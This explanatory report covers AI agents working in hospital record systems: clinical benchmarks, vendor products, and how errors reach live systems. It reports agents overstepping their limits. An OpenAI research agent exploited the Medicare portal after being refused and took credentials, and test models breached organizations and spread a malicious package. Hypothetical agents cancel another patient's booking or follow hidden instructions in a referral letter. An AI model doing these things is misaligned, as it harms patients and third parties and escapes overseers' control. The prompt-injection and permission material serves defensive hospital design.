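*PhysicianBench* comes closer to answering that question, because it tests stronger models and carries out their orders. Its 100 tasks come from real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice, and a typical task takes 27 tool calls. Each task runs on its own server, and a program checks afterwards whether the right orders are in the record. GPT-5.5 did best in May 2026, completing 46.3% of the tasks on a single attempt and 28% in all three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 31.7%. Newer models may well do better, but the scores show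 that these tasks are much harder than the short ones in the older benchmark.

About half of all failed checks concerned clinical reasoning, and about a fifth concerned the orders themselves. In a closer comparison of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the most common failure with orders was that the agent wrote the correct action in its note but never created the order. The host can guard against this by showing a list of the orders the server actually created beside the model's text.

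### MIRA and the simulated emergency department

In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (*Nature*, June 2026), Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues tested an agent called MIRA on whole emergency visits. MIRA runs on GPT-4o and uses an early OpenAI reasoning model for planning. It starts with a patient's main complaint, asks questions, orders tests, makes a diagnosis, prescribes drugs, schedules procedures and admits the patient.

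The 574 cases come from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. A second model plays the patient and answers only from the real patient's written history. MIRA has 11 tools with more than 85,000 options, but over 80,000 of these are procedure codes, which it finds through a text search. Its requests create FHIR records in a sandboxed EHR, a copy not connected to any real hospital.

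MIRA's diagnosis matched the one in the hospital's records in 88.9% of the 574 cases. It missed two of 148 appendicitis cases, but correctly diagnosed 77.6% of urinary tract infections and 72.4% of pneumonias. Ferber and colleagues also had physicians work through 311 of the cases with the same simulated patients and tools. MIRA was right in 87.8% of these, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a group of four residents and two board-certified physicians.

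The selection of patients makes this comparison less decisive than it appears from the numbers. All the patients had one of eight diagnoses. The researchers left out patients whom the hospital had admitted under a completely different working diagnosis, so there were few cases in which the first impression had been badly wrong.

The physicians worked in an interface that the researchers had built for the study. It imitated a commercial EHR but had no ready-made panels of blood tests, so physicians had to tick each test separately, while a model can list thirty tests in one call as easily as three. This difference may explain some of the gap between MIRA, which requested 51.1% of the blood tests in the original records, and the board-certified physicians, who requested 28.3%. Having fewer test results could in turn have led the physicians to miss some diagnoses.

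The same doubt applies to treatment. MIRA followed drug guidelines more often than the board-certified physicians did, by an average of 35 percentage points. For example, it was more likely to order intravenous fluids for pancreatitis. But physicians in a simulation have less reason to enter every routine order than physicians treating real patients.

MIRA's admission decisions erred on the side of caution. In a separate test with 80 constructed cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), a modified version admitted all 38 patients who needed admission and nine of the 42 who could have gone home.

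### The review of 468 prescriptions

MIRA's prescribing tool has separate fields for the dose, unit, route, frequency and treatment period. For coded fields such as the route, the software lets the model enter only values from an approved list. A board-certified physician checked 468 of MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients, including new orders and drugs the patients already took at home.

| Field | Correct | Wrong |
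|---|---|---|
| Route | 453 | 15 |
| Dose | 457 | 11 |
| Unit | 460 | 8 |
| Frequency | 464 | 4 |
| Treatment period | 466 | 2 |
| Unit of the period | 467 | 1 |
| Written instructions | 467 | 1 |

Each field was right at least 96.8% of the time, but each patient had about eight prescriptions, so the 42 errors averaged three for every four patients. Some prescriptions may have contained several errors, so the share with at least one is between 3% and 9%. The route was wrong most often, even though the tool accepted only valid routes.

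The physician also screened the 56 patients for six kinds of danger and found only one, duplicate treatment, in three patients. One had a repeated order for ondansetron, another had overlapping warfarin and enoxaparin, and the third received insulin and glucose for high potassium. He judged all three cases clinically reasonable but thought the instructions could have been clearer. He found no high-severity drug interactions, doses unsuited to the patient's kidneys, drugs that conflicted with an allergy, drug combinations that were risky for the heart's rhythm, or unsafe opioid prescriptions.

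MIRA's true rate of high-severity interactions could be above zero even though none were found in 56 patients. If MIRA caused such an interaction in 5% of patients, the chance of seeing none in 56 would be 0.95⁵⁶, or about 6%. Statisticians commonly rule out a rate only if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time, which here means rates above about 5.2%. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of patients, gives almost the same answer, 5.4%.

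Lower rates are even easier to miss. If one patient in 50 had an interaction, about a third of reviews of this size would include no cases. A hospital would need about 3,000 patients with no events to show that the rate is below one in 1,000.

The review had even less evidence about some of the dangers. For example, only patients with weak kidneys can show whether MIRA adjusts doses for them, and they were presumably a minority of the 56. The physician could also rate a case "likely safe" when nothing in the record contradicted that, so missing information counted in MIRA's favor. He was the only reviewer, though he did not know whether a response came from MIRA or from a physician.

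In a separate check, MIRA recorded 95.2% of the drugs on the hospital's own list of what patients were taking before they arrived, so it missed about one in 20. If a missed drug is an anticoagulant, an agent may order enoxaparin on top of it, and a search for duplicates in the EHR won't find it.

Ferber and colleagues acknowledge that real patients give less orderly accounts than their simulated ones. They also can't rule out that GPT-4o saw MIMIC-IV during training. This is unlikely because access to the database requires registration, but they advise treating the results as a possible upper bound. They call for studies in real hospitals and expect agents to start with narrower tasks, such as compiling lists of home drugs or suggesting orders for a physician to review. The 468 prescriptions never went to a pharmacist or a patient, so nobody knows how many of the 11 wrong doses would have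 reached a patient.

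## What hospital products let models do now

MIRA and the agents in the benchmarks worked in copies of an EHR, where they could not harm patients. Commercial products now give models two ways to work in the records that hospitals use for care. A model can use a defined interface, which offers a list of named operations such as searching for a patient's weight or drafting an enoxaparin order, or it can act as a computer-use agent and work through the screen.

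### Named operations and mouse clicks

When a hospital connects a model through a defined interface, it limits what the model can do by choosing which operations the interface offers. For example, a model that can only search for lab results and draft orders can't sign those orders.

These interfaces take time to build, and many programs that hospital staff use don't have one. Pearl Health, a US company that works with independent medical practices, became interested in computer-use agents because its practices can use any EHR, and connecting to all the different EHRs is complicated. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) gives the example of an MRI scan that needs *prior authorization*, an insurer's approval before the patient can have it. The information the insurer wants may already be in the chart, but a staff member still has to find it and type it into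 the insurer's website. An agent that can click and type can do this without a new connection between the two systems.

Because the agent works in a logged-in session, it has all the rights of that account. If the account belongs to a doctor who signs orders, the agent can sign them too, even with an instruction in the prompt to leave orders alone.

When an agent works from screenshots, it is hard to block only its dangerous clicks. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford benchmark for computer-use agents, lists twelve actions for such an agent, including clicking at a position, typing text, pressing a key, scrolling and waiting. None of them refers to an order, so software that enforces the rule "never sign an order" would have to recognize the Sign button on every screen where it appears, and also cover keyboard shortcuts and the Enter key. It might stop working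 when the EHR's maker moves the button.

The benchmark's other list of actions is easier to restrict. Here the agent receives an accessibility tree, a structured description of a page's buttons and fields, in which each button has its own identifier. The host could then refuse any click on the button that signs an order. But Bedi and colleagues point out that real EHRs and insurers' portals don't usually provide such clean, stable identifiers.

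Model makers' controls tend to be broader. According to Collab365's *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision*, OpenAI left computer use off by default for enterprise customers when it launched Astra, its flagship model. Administrators who turn it on can limit the approved websites and desktop programs, restrict uploads and downloads, and choose when a person must confirm an action. A limit on programs can keep an agent out of a hospital's email, but it can't give the agent access to the patient's weight while blocking the Sign button, because both are in the EHR. For that, the hospital needs an account with fewer rights or a confirmation step.

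Confirmation can also depend on the model asking for it. OpenAI designed its first computer-use agent to ask the user before sensitive actions, such as entering login details. If the model decides when to ask, it asks only about actions it recognizes as sensitive.

### What current products may read, draft and commit

The table covers four products as of November 2026. It draws on OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Healthcare*, OpenAI's announcement of its agents and Oracle's product page. The details of Google's product come from Engadget's *Google turns Gemini towards medical paperwork*.

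| Product | Reads | Drafts | Commits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's Epic plugin | Notes, lab results, medications | Text in ChatGPT, outside the record | Nothing | Available to organizations after setup |
| OpenAI's computer-use agents | Whatever the account can open | Messages, notes, forms | Whatever the account can commit, subject to the organization's approval settings | Available since 16 November |
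| Gemini for healthcare | Health records, billing platforms, guidelines | Next steps and multi-step workflows | Not specified | In preview |
| Oracle Health AI Agents | Patient charts | Notes, orders, billing codes | No clinical action specified | Partly available, partly planned |

The Epic plugin, which OpenAI launched in September, connects ChatGPT to Epic through a defined interface, FHIR. An administrator registers ChatGPT with Epic's login system and enters the address where the hospital's Epic system receives FHIR requests. Each user then signs in with a personal Epic account, and ChatGPT can open only the charts that person is already allowed to see. For the woman who needs enoxaparin, ChatGPT could find her weight and creatinine and suggest 50 mg once daily, but her doctor would have to enter the order.

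Before the launch, OpenAI had physicians rate ChatGPT's responses on 27 kinds of task that use the record, such as reviewing medications or preparing for a visit. Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources* reports that 99.1% of the 4,363 ratings were "safe", which leaves about 40 that were not. UCSF Health in San Francisco is the pilot partner, and its chief executive said frontline teams were still helping to validate the tool.

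Two months later, OpenAI released computer-use agents for the same customers. The plugin remains read-only, but a hospital can now also let an OpenAI model operate the EHR through the screen, where it can write to the EHR. A hospital that has approved ChatGPT as a read-only tool therefore needs to check whether each new feature works through the plugin or the screen.

OpenAI offers the agents through its API (the interface for developers), ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Clinicians. Organizations can configure approvals, choose what an agent can access and record audit logs. A hospital's settings therefore partly determine whether an agent may submit an authorization request or only fill it in. OpenAI is working on the agents with the insurance and pharmacy groups Cigna and CVS Health and the clinical software makers Abridge and Ambience. *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating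 with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (Landi, 2026) describes this work as testing, with referrals and prior authorizations among the first uses.

OpenAI also added more than 20 plugins from other companies on the same day. *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT for Healthcare* (Pennic, 2026) lists among them UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians, and Elation, the EHR maker. A plugin for a reference work doesn't need to write to a chart, but one for an EHR might, so a hospital has to check what each plugin can do. OpenAI's own plugin for public health data is simpler to assess because all its apps are read-only and none opens patient charts.

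Google has been less specific about what its product may do by itself. Gemini for healthcare gathers information from records and billing systems, suggests next steps and generates multi-step workflows. Google promises human oversight "where appropriate" and says that "consequential decisions remain in qualified hands", but these phrases leave unclear whether the software may, for example, submit a claim without human approval. Customers in the preview include HCA Healthcare, Northwell Health and Stanford School of Medicine.

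Oracle's agents summarize charts, draft notes and orders, and suggest billing codes. Patients can use them to manage their own appointments. But much of the administrative work described on Oracle's page is still planned, including tracking referrals, checking insurance eligibility, drafting prior authorizations and handling denied claims. The page can mislead a quick reader because its introduction describes automated prior authorization in the present tense, while the entry further down calls it "planned". Oracle adds that customers should not rely on the planned features when deciding what to buy.

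Epic has its own agents as well. In August 2025, it announced Art for clinicians, Emmie for patients and Penny for billing staff.

### OpenAI's test on inbox tasks

Clinicians receive messages, test results and refill requests in an inbox inside the EHR. OpenAI tested its agents on tasks that physicians designed to simulate this work. Pennic describes one task in which the agent read notes about a child's fracture and a log of the child's weight. It then drafted a message to the caregiver with ibuprofen dosing instructions and advice on cast care, and wrote a separate note for the chart. It left the message unsent and the note unsigned so that a clinician could review both.

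Reviewers rated 99% of GPT-6 Astra's work on 325 tasks clinically safe. Because the company rounded the percentage, the number of tasks not rated safe could be anywhere from two to four. At that rate, a clinic that gave the agent 1,000 such tasks a week would get roughly 6 to 12 drafts that these reviewers would not have called safe. Some might be vague about when to call the doctor, and others might give the wrong dose. A child's ibuprofen dose depends on weight, so an agent that reads an old weight entry can make the same mistake as with the enoxaparin.

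Physicians also rated the work "very helpful" or "extremely helpful" in 93% of 646 assessments. A draft can be safe but not very useful, for instance if it only tells the caregiver to phone the clinic.

OpenAI ran this evaluation of its own product, although Pennic calls the reviewers independent. It also set both models, Astra and the smaller GPT-6 Luna, to their maximum reasoning effort, so a hospital that chooses a lower setting may get worse results. The figures would be easier to interpret alongside the same reviewers' ratings of replies that doctors wrote themselves, since doctors also send some unsafe messages.

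Astra drafted messages in these tasks but did not send them. The 99% therefore applies to material that a clinician would still check, and it is not evidence about an agent that sends its own messages.

### HealthAdminBench

Administrative work often requires the agent to submit or record something. HealthAdminBench is based on more than 100 hours of observing staff and simulates four websites: an EHR that resembles Epic, two insurers' portals and a fax service. All the patients are synthetic. The benchmark has 60 tasks on prior authorization, 60 on denied claims and appeals, and 15 on orders for home medical equipment. In the harder tasks, the agent must collect information from the chart, file a request with the insurer and record the result in the EHR. In some of these, a document is missing or invalid and the agent should stop.

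The researchers divided the tasks into 1,698 pass-or-fail subtasks, and an agent completes a task only if it passes every subtask in it. In one of the easier tasks, which Steel.dev quotes on its leaderboard for the benchmark, the agent has to check whether a patient's insurer requires authorization for an eye appointment referral, document the answer and clear the referral from the worklist. An agent that skips only the last step earns most of the points, but the referral stays on the list and a staff member has to deal with it.

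In Bedi and colleagues' April 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, using the company's own computer-use software, passed 82.8% of the subtasks but completed only 36 of the 135 tasks (26.7%). Claude Opus 4.6, using Anthropic's software, passed slightly fewer subtasks but completed more tasks (36.3%).

| Type of subtask | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 96.5% | 96.1% |
| Transferring documents | 92.3% | 94.3% |
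| Filling in forms | 88.9% | 84.9% |
| Writing notes | 74.3% | 84.4% |
| Final actions, such as submitting a form | 70.7% | 66.2% |
| Clinical reasoning | 61.3% | 77.0% |

Both agents were very good at finding information and much worse at actions that take effect, such as sending a fax or clearing a referral. Some of these failures may have begun earlier in the task, because an agent that runs out of steps never reaches the submit button. Bedi and colleagues read through Claude's attempts and found that it rarely went back for information it had missed and often lost details it had not written down.

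OpenAI now reports a much higher score for GPT-6 Astra, 94.3% of the available points on HealthAdminBench. This score measures rubric points earned, not tasks completed. If each subtask counts for one point, Astra missed about 97 subtasks. It could have completed as few as 38 of the 135 tasks (28%) if each miss was in a different task, or more than 90% if the misses were concentrated in a handful of tasks. The true figure is probably in between, because GPT-5.4's failures tended to cluster in the same tasks. A hospital needs the completion rate to know how often staff would have to finish or repair the agent's work.

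It is also hard to tell how much of the rise from 82.8% to 94.3% comes from the model. In the April tests, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14.8% of the tasks with the researchers' standard software and 36.3% with Anthropic's. Changing the software raised GPT-5.4's completion rate from 5.9% to 26.7%. Steel.dev also found that setup affects the scores on its leaderboard more than the choice of model does. Steel.dev lists scores that Anthropic produced using its own version of the benchmark, separate instructions for each portal, and Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader. Anthropic cautions against comparing these scores directly with the published results.

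The original benchmark has a similar weakness in its grading. A program checks 1,177 subtasks, and GPT-5.4 grades the other 521, which involve free text such as the reasons for an appeal. The researchers tested this grader on 60 subtasks and found 93.3% agreement, but all 60 came from Claude's attempts. They did not test whether GPT-5.4 grades its own writing more generously. If it does, that could explain part of its lead over Claude in writing notes.

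The researchers trained Qwen 3.5, an open model, on 100 of the tasks and tested it on the other 35. Training raised its completion rate by 23 percentage points to 40%, or 14 tasks, which was 14 points above the best commercial model. The test was small, and these agents worked from accessibility trees. The trained model had also practiced on the same four websites, so it might do less well at a hospital whose screens look different.

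Real portals pose difficulties that the benchmark leaves out. They log users out after inactivity, ask for a code from a phone and change their layout without warning. Insurers also change their rules. A fax to the wrong number has no consequences in a simulation, but in a hospital it would disclose a patient's PHI.

### Where health systems use agents

As of February 2026, health systems used agents mostly for administration, according to executives who spoke to Becker's Hospital Review. Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, reported the largest effect in IT support, where an agent had sorted more than 150,000 incident tickets in five months. Another agent had resolved about 35,000 employees' human resources questions. These are Intermountain's own figures, and neither use requires access to a patient's chart.

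Other agents at Intermountain affect patients more directly. One tool compares clinical documentation with insurers' requirements, and call-center agents cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments. The hospital classes this work as administrative, but a cancellation is a write that takes effect at once, and if the agent cancels the wrong appointment, a patient could miss a scan or a course of treatment.

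Clinical use was much rarer. Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents, and its chief digital officer said governance, security and monitoring had to come first. An executive at Northwestern Medicine said of high-stakes clinical work, "we're still in the first inning". HonorHealth in Arizona was using agents to follow up with patients after discharge and arrange testing before surgery, but it had not extended them beyond the departments responsible for those tasks.

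Early customers of ChatGPT for Healthcare also began with lower-risk work. AdventHealth piloted it for billing-related tasks, such as reviewing charts after discharge, and for training young doctors, according to *Why hospitals are betting on ChatGPT for Healthcare* in Becker's Hospital Review. AdventHealth's chief AI officer valued that the product restricted some apps and connectors and had no connection to the live internet. Computer-use agents that log in to insurers' websites need that connection, so a hospital that chose the product for its isolation would have to reconsider that decision before turning them on.

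Use appears to have grown rapidly since then, but the evidence comes from vendors. *Claude computer use in healthcare* (Locatelli, 2026) reports that Asteroid, Locatelli's employer, runs thousands of computer-use agents a week in healthcare, eight times as many as six months earlier. A single clinic can account for hundreds of runs, so this figure doesn't show how many health systems use the agents.

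## How errors reach real systems

An agent that runs thousands of times a week will make even rare mistakes regularly. A mistake affects a real system when other software carries it out, which can happen in four ways. The model can take a wrong action that its permissions allow, or do something outside its task that nothing prevents. It can follow an instruction hidden in a document. It can also act in a test that its developers wrongly believe is isolated from live systems.

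### Wrong actions within the permissions

Suppose a hospital lets its assistant place live orders for enoxaparin. The assistant uses the old weight of 70 kg and orders 70 mg twice daily for the woman who needs 50 mg once daily. The EHR accepts the order because the assistant has permission to place it and every field is valid. If a reply is lost and the assistant places the order again, the EHR accepts the second order for the same reasons. The doctor or the pharmacist could still stop the wrong dose, and the hospital could prevent it with a tool that refuses old weights.

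The error is harder to catch when agents build on each other's work. If a note-writing agent copies 70 kg into today's admission note, the ordering agent and the pharmacist both see a weight with today's date on it. Halamka and Cerrato, in *An Expanding Role for Agentic AI in Healthcare*, warn that agents can magnify a model's errors by turning its output into actions, and that chaining several models can compound the errors and make it harder to work out what went wrong. The hospital could require agents to take weights only from recorded measurements, not from notes.

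### Actions outside the task

A doctor asks a scheduling agent to book an ultrasound of a patient's leg this week, but the clinic is full. The agent's account can cancel appointments, so it cancels another patient's scan and books that slot. The doctor gets the appointment and may never learn how the agent found it. The hospital could have prevented this by giving the agent an account that can only book free slots.

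In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's digital intelligence agency, published a warning about a similar case at a gym. According to ASD (2026), which cites ABC News, an AI assistant altered a booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it.

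### The Medicare portal

Limiting an account's permissions does not restrict an agent that bypasses the login. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent bypassed the login and broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a Services Australia website where researchers look up aggregate figures. Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance program.

OpenAI was running an experimental model for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the model's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. OpenAI wanted the model to use published statistics, but the model had trouble finding them. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute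 of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare site. This happened on 18 June in the United States and early on 19 June in Australia.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the site had refused some of the model's requests (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The model then examined the site's source code and found a way to make the server run commands sent through the public page, without an account or password.

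There is no evidence that the model accessed any patient's records. OpenAI found none in its own review, and Australian officials said the site holds only aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems for individual claims. The officials' statement is more reassuring, because it would mean the site had no patient records to disclose.

OpenAI's account of what else the model accessed has changed. In its first email to Services Australia, the company said the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. It said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI apologized publicly in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the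 company this time acknowledged that the model had retrieved credentials as well as internal files and aggregate statistics.

An intruder can keep using a stolen credential until someone replaces it, so an agency that relied on the email might have left a working one in place. A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September still reported no evidence that anyone had accessed credentials. Albanese said the following week that the evidence then available showed no broader compromise of the network.

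OpenAI took nearly two months to notice the break-in. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company then searched billions of earlier runs for similar behavior. Its security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August. OpenAI waited another 29 days, until 10 September, to email Services Australia at an address meant for security tips from the public.

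Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, rated its impact as "low" and took the site offline that evening, 88 days after the break-in. Until then, someone else could presumably have used the flaw. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September, and the public learned of it on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

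On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it had learned to notify people even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

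Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles at first described the activity on three government websites other than the Medicare site as "entirely normal", with access only to public information. But OpenAI later reported that its agents had found an exposed access key at the Victorian Department of Health and used it to retrieve reporting settings and aggregate survey results. They had also obtained configuration data and logs from a crime statistics site in New South Wales. OpenAI found no access to individual medical or crime records at either. By the time of the hearing, it had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five government websites.

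The government completed a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. It did not release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The public therefore still relies largely on OpenAI for information about the model's actions. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

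Both organizations could have done more to prevent the break-in. OpenAI has since added network restrictions and monitoring, which it could have done before giving an experimental model access to the internet. Services Australia was running an old system with a serious flaw and didn't notice when a model exploited it. The minister has asked for the data to move to a newer, better-protected platform. Someone else's agent could break into a hospital's old patient portal in the same way, even if the hospital uses no AI itself.

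### Tests with a connection to live systems

OpenAI intended its research model to use the internet, whereas Anthropic's problem was with tests that it had set up incorrectly. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organizations during these tests, which went back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Mythos 5 had also made a malicious package for PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

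Cybersecurity tests often ask a model to break into practice targets. A model that attacks may be doing what its developers asked, and only the isolation of the test environment keeps the attack harmless. Whoever sets up the test is best placed to check that isolation. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites.

A hospital can make the same kind of mistake with much simpler software. Suppose it copies its EHR to test a new ordering agent and replaces the patients' names but keeps their numbers. It also forgets to change the address where the copy sends drug orders. When the agent orders enoxaparin for a fictitious patient 1042, the real pharmacy receives an order for the real patient 1042. Software that matches patients by number alone won't detect that the names differ, though a pharmacist may.

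The hospital's IT staff could prevent this by blocking the test environment's network connections to live systems and by giving it separate credentials that live systems reject. Before the agent runs, they can send a harmless request from the test environment to the real pharmacy system and confirm that it fails. They should repeat this check after each change to the settings, since a change may reconnect the test environment to live systems.

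### Instructions hidden in a document

A model receives the doctor's request and the contents of a document as parts of the same conversation. It has learned to follow instructions in text, but it has no fully reliable way to tell which instructions come from someone with the authority to give them. This weakness allows *prompt injection*, in which the material a model reads contains text that the model wrongly follows as an instruction.

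In a hospital, a prompt injection can come from a patient's message, a faxed letter, an uploaded file or a web page. Researchers have shown in simulated settings that these injections can change a model's medical answers.

Suppose a clinic sends a referral letter about the woman with the blood clot, and somebody has hidden an instruction for AI software in the file. Her doctor asks the assistant to summarize the letter. If the assistant can also cancel orders, it might cancel her enoxaparin and then produce an ordinary summary, giving the doctor no reason to check the order. The clinic might have noticed the altered file. The hospital could have prevented the cancellation, whatever the letter contained, by not letting an assistant that reads outside letters cancel orders.

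Model makers train their models to ignore such instructions, and a hospital can add software that screens documents for them. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but an attacker can keep trying new wording until one version works. A more dependable remedy is to prevent the part of the system that reads untrusted text from committing any action. The hospital then has some protection even when the model follows an attacker's instructions.

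One way to do this uses two models. The first reads the letter, has no tools, and must return its answer in a fixed set of fields:

```json
{
  "weight_kg": 50,
  "weight_date": "2026-10-05",
  "takes_anticoagulant": false
}
```

The host software checks that the weight is a plausible number, the date is a real date and the last value is true or false. It discards everything else. The second model receives these values along with the doctor's request and can draft an order, but it doesn't receive the letter. An instruction in the letter to cancel the enoxaparin can't reach the second model, because none of the fields can contain one.

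The hidden text can still corrupt the values. It might make the first model report a weight of 70 kg, so the doctor needs to see that the weight came from an outside letter. The separation limits the attacker to false values in known fields, which the hospital can check like any other data.

The design also loses information. If the letter mentions that the woman bled heavily on a similar drug last year, the second model won't take this into account because there is no field for it. A free-text field would solve this but could also let a hidden instruction through. It is safer to show a free-text summary to the doctor but not to the second model.

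More simply, the host can withdraw all write tools once outside text enters a conversation. The doctor can still ask questions about the letter, but has to start a new conversation to change an order. The host should withdraw web search too, because a hidden instruction could make the model put patient data into a query.

Both designs depend on the host correctly identifying which text came from outside. If a clerk files the letter in the chart, an agent may read it months later as part of the hospital's own record. The EHR therefore needs to keep a label on the letter showing its source, and the host has to treat the text as untrusted each time an agent reads it.

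### Limiting the damage

Some errors will get past all of these defenses, so a hospital also needs to limit how many patients one error can affect. Suppose a faulty update makes an agent enter every enoxaparin order as twice daily. If the agent renews 200 orders overnight, the morning staff may find 200 orders to check. If the host pauses after every ten orders until a pharmacist reviews them, the error reaches at most ten patients before the first review. This *rate limit* doesn't protect those ten, and if the hospital sets it too low, other patients will wait for drugs they need.

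Staff also need a way to stop the agent. ASD (2026) advises having mechanisms to interrupt or halt an agent, together with live monitoring and alerts for unauthorized behavior. The control should make the host refuse all further tool calls, because a typed request to stop works only if the model follows it. It should also cancel the agent's access to the EHR in case the host is at fault. A pharmacist who notices a problem at 3 a.m. must be able to use the control or reach someone who can.

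Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause harm. Suppose the agent is replacing the woman's twice-daily anticoagulant order with a once-daily one. If someone stops it after it has cancelled the old order but before it has created the new one, she has no anticoagulant order. The host should therefore give staff a list of unfinished tasks whenever someone stops the agent.

The hospital then has to find out what the agent did. OpenAI said in early October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for incidents like the one in Australia, and by the hearing it had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide. A hospital has far less data to search, but the work can still be slow if the agent's orders look like everyone else's. If the host tags every change with the run's identifier, staff can retrieve a complete list of them.

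Restoring the whole EHR from last night's backup would remove the agent's errors, but it would also remove every correct entry staff had made since. Reversing only the agent's changes avoids this if the system stored the previous values. Staff still have to check whether anyone has since changed the same order. They should also keep the wrong entry visible and marked as corrected, because it may explain why a nurse gave a particular dose. The most urgent patients are those who have already received a drug because of a wrong entry.

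A backup can also fail when someone needs it. A 2024 audit found that Services Australia's recovery plans did not cover all its systems and that the agency was not testing whether it could recover its backups, according to Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*.

While the agent is off, people have to do its work. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), recommends planning a substitute workflow before a tool goes into use, so that taking it offline doesn't disrupt care. For the enoxaparin assistant, this could be a printed dosing table and a pharmacist who calculates each patient's creatinine clearance. For an agent that handles prior authorizations, it could be a list of open requests and the insurers' phone numbers. Staff need to practice these procedures now and then, because they lose familiarity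 with work an agent normally does.

### Why incident reports miss AI errors

Hospitals learn about many errors from reports by staff, patients and families. Joyce and colleagues explain why this system can miss errors that involve AI. Patients usually can't see the AI tools a hospital uses, so they may not mention one in their reports. Staff may not know that a tool is part of their workflow, or may attribute its error to something else. If a doctor signed the assistant's order for 70 mg twice daily, the person reporting the error might blame her for choosing the wrong dose. Software updates can also change a tool's risks without its users noticing.

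These conclusions come from a workshop and conversations with health systems, developers, regulators and other experts, not from a count of missed reports. They make it plausible that hospitals overlook such events, but they don't show how many.

Neither the Duke paper nor the published accounts of the Medicare breach document a patient injury caused by an agent's tool call. This is weak evidence that no such injuries have occurred, because the Medicare site was not used to treat patients, and a hospital that doesn't record an agent's involvement may attribute an injury to another cause.

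Duke Health added an AI flag to its ordinary safety reports, so staff don't need to learn a separate system. When someone flags an event, a clinical reviewer with AI expertise and a member of the AI governance team join the usual investigation. They work with the people responsible for the tool and record the severity, the root cause and the steps taken to prevent a repeat. A separate database holds complaints that aren't safety events, such as a tool that is awkward to use. Dashboards show the frequency and severity of problems for each tool and location.

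The flag depends on the reporter suspecting that AI played a part. For agents that write to the EHR, the hospital could set the flag automatically from the audit log. A report about the woman's enoxaparin would then show that an agent had drafted the order, even if the nurse who filed the report did not know. The report should also record the model's version, since the hospital may have updated the model by the time anyone investigates.

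Near misses, errors that someone catches before they cause harm, are especially likely to go unreported. A pharmacist who corrects 70 mg to 50 mg has solved the immediate problem and may see no reason to report it. But near misses are often more common than injuries, and ten similar corrections in a month could reveal a faulty tool before it hurts anyone. If ten hospitals use the same tool, each may see only one of those corrections. Joyce and colleagues therefore recommend sharing safety data between health systems, with legal protections for those that report.

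Australia's rapid review similarly recommended exploring protections for AI developers that promptly disclose incidents and near misses. It also asked the government to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, but Albanese has presented this as a firm commitment in The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. A reporting duty on developers would cover a case like the Medicare breach, in which OpenAI had the logs. It might not cover a wrong dose from a hospital's own agent, because the developer may never learn what happened to the patient.

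## How permissions are set and enforced

The assistant that followed the hidden instruction in the referral letter could cancel the woman's enoxaparin only because someone had given it permission to cancel orders. When a hospital sets an assistant's permissions, it has to decide which program may act, for which user, on which patient's record, with which operations, for what purpose and for how long.

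The dosing assistant acts for the doctor of patient 1042, who needs enoxaparin for a clot. It needs to read her weight and creatinine and draft one enoxaparin order, and 15 minutes should be enough. Under the rule of *least privilege*, a user or program gets only the access its task needs. Each limit the hospital doesn't set gives the assistant more access than that. Without an end time, for example, the assistant could still open the patient's chart after she has gone home.

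### Effective access

The user, the agent, the tool and the task each set a limit, and the assistant's *effective access* is only what all four allow.

| Limit | What it allows in the example |
|---|---|
| The user | The doctor can open the charts on her wards and write and sign orders |
| The agent | The assistant can read test results and draft orders for any doctor who uses it |
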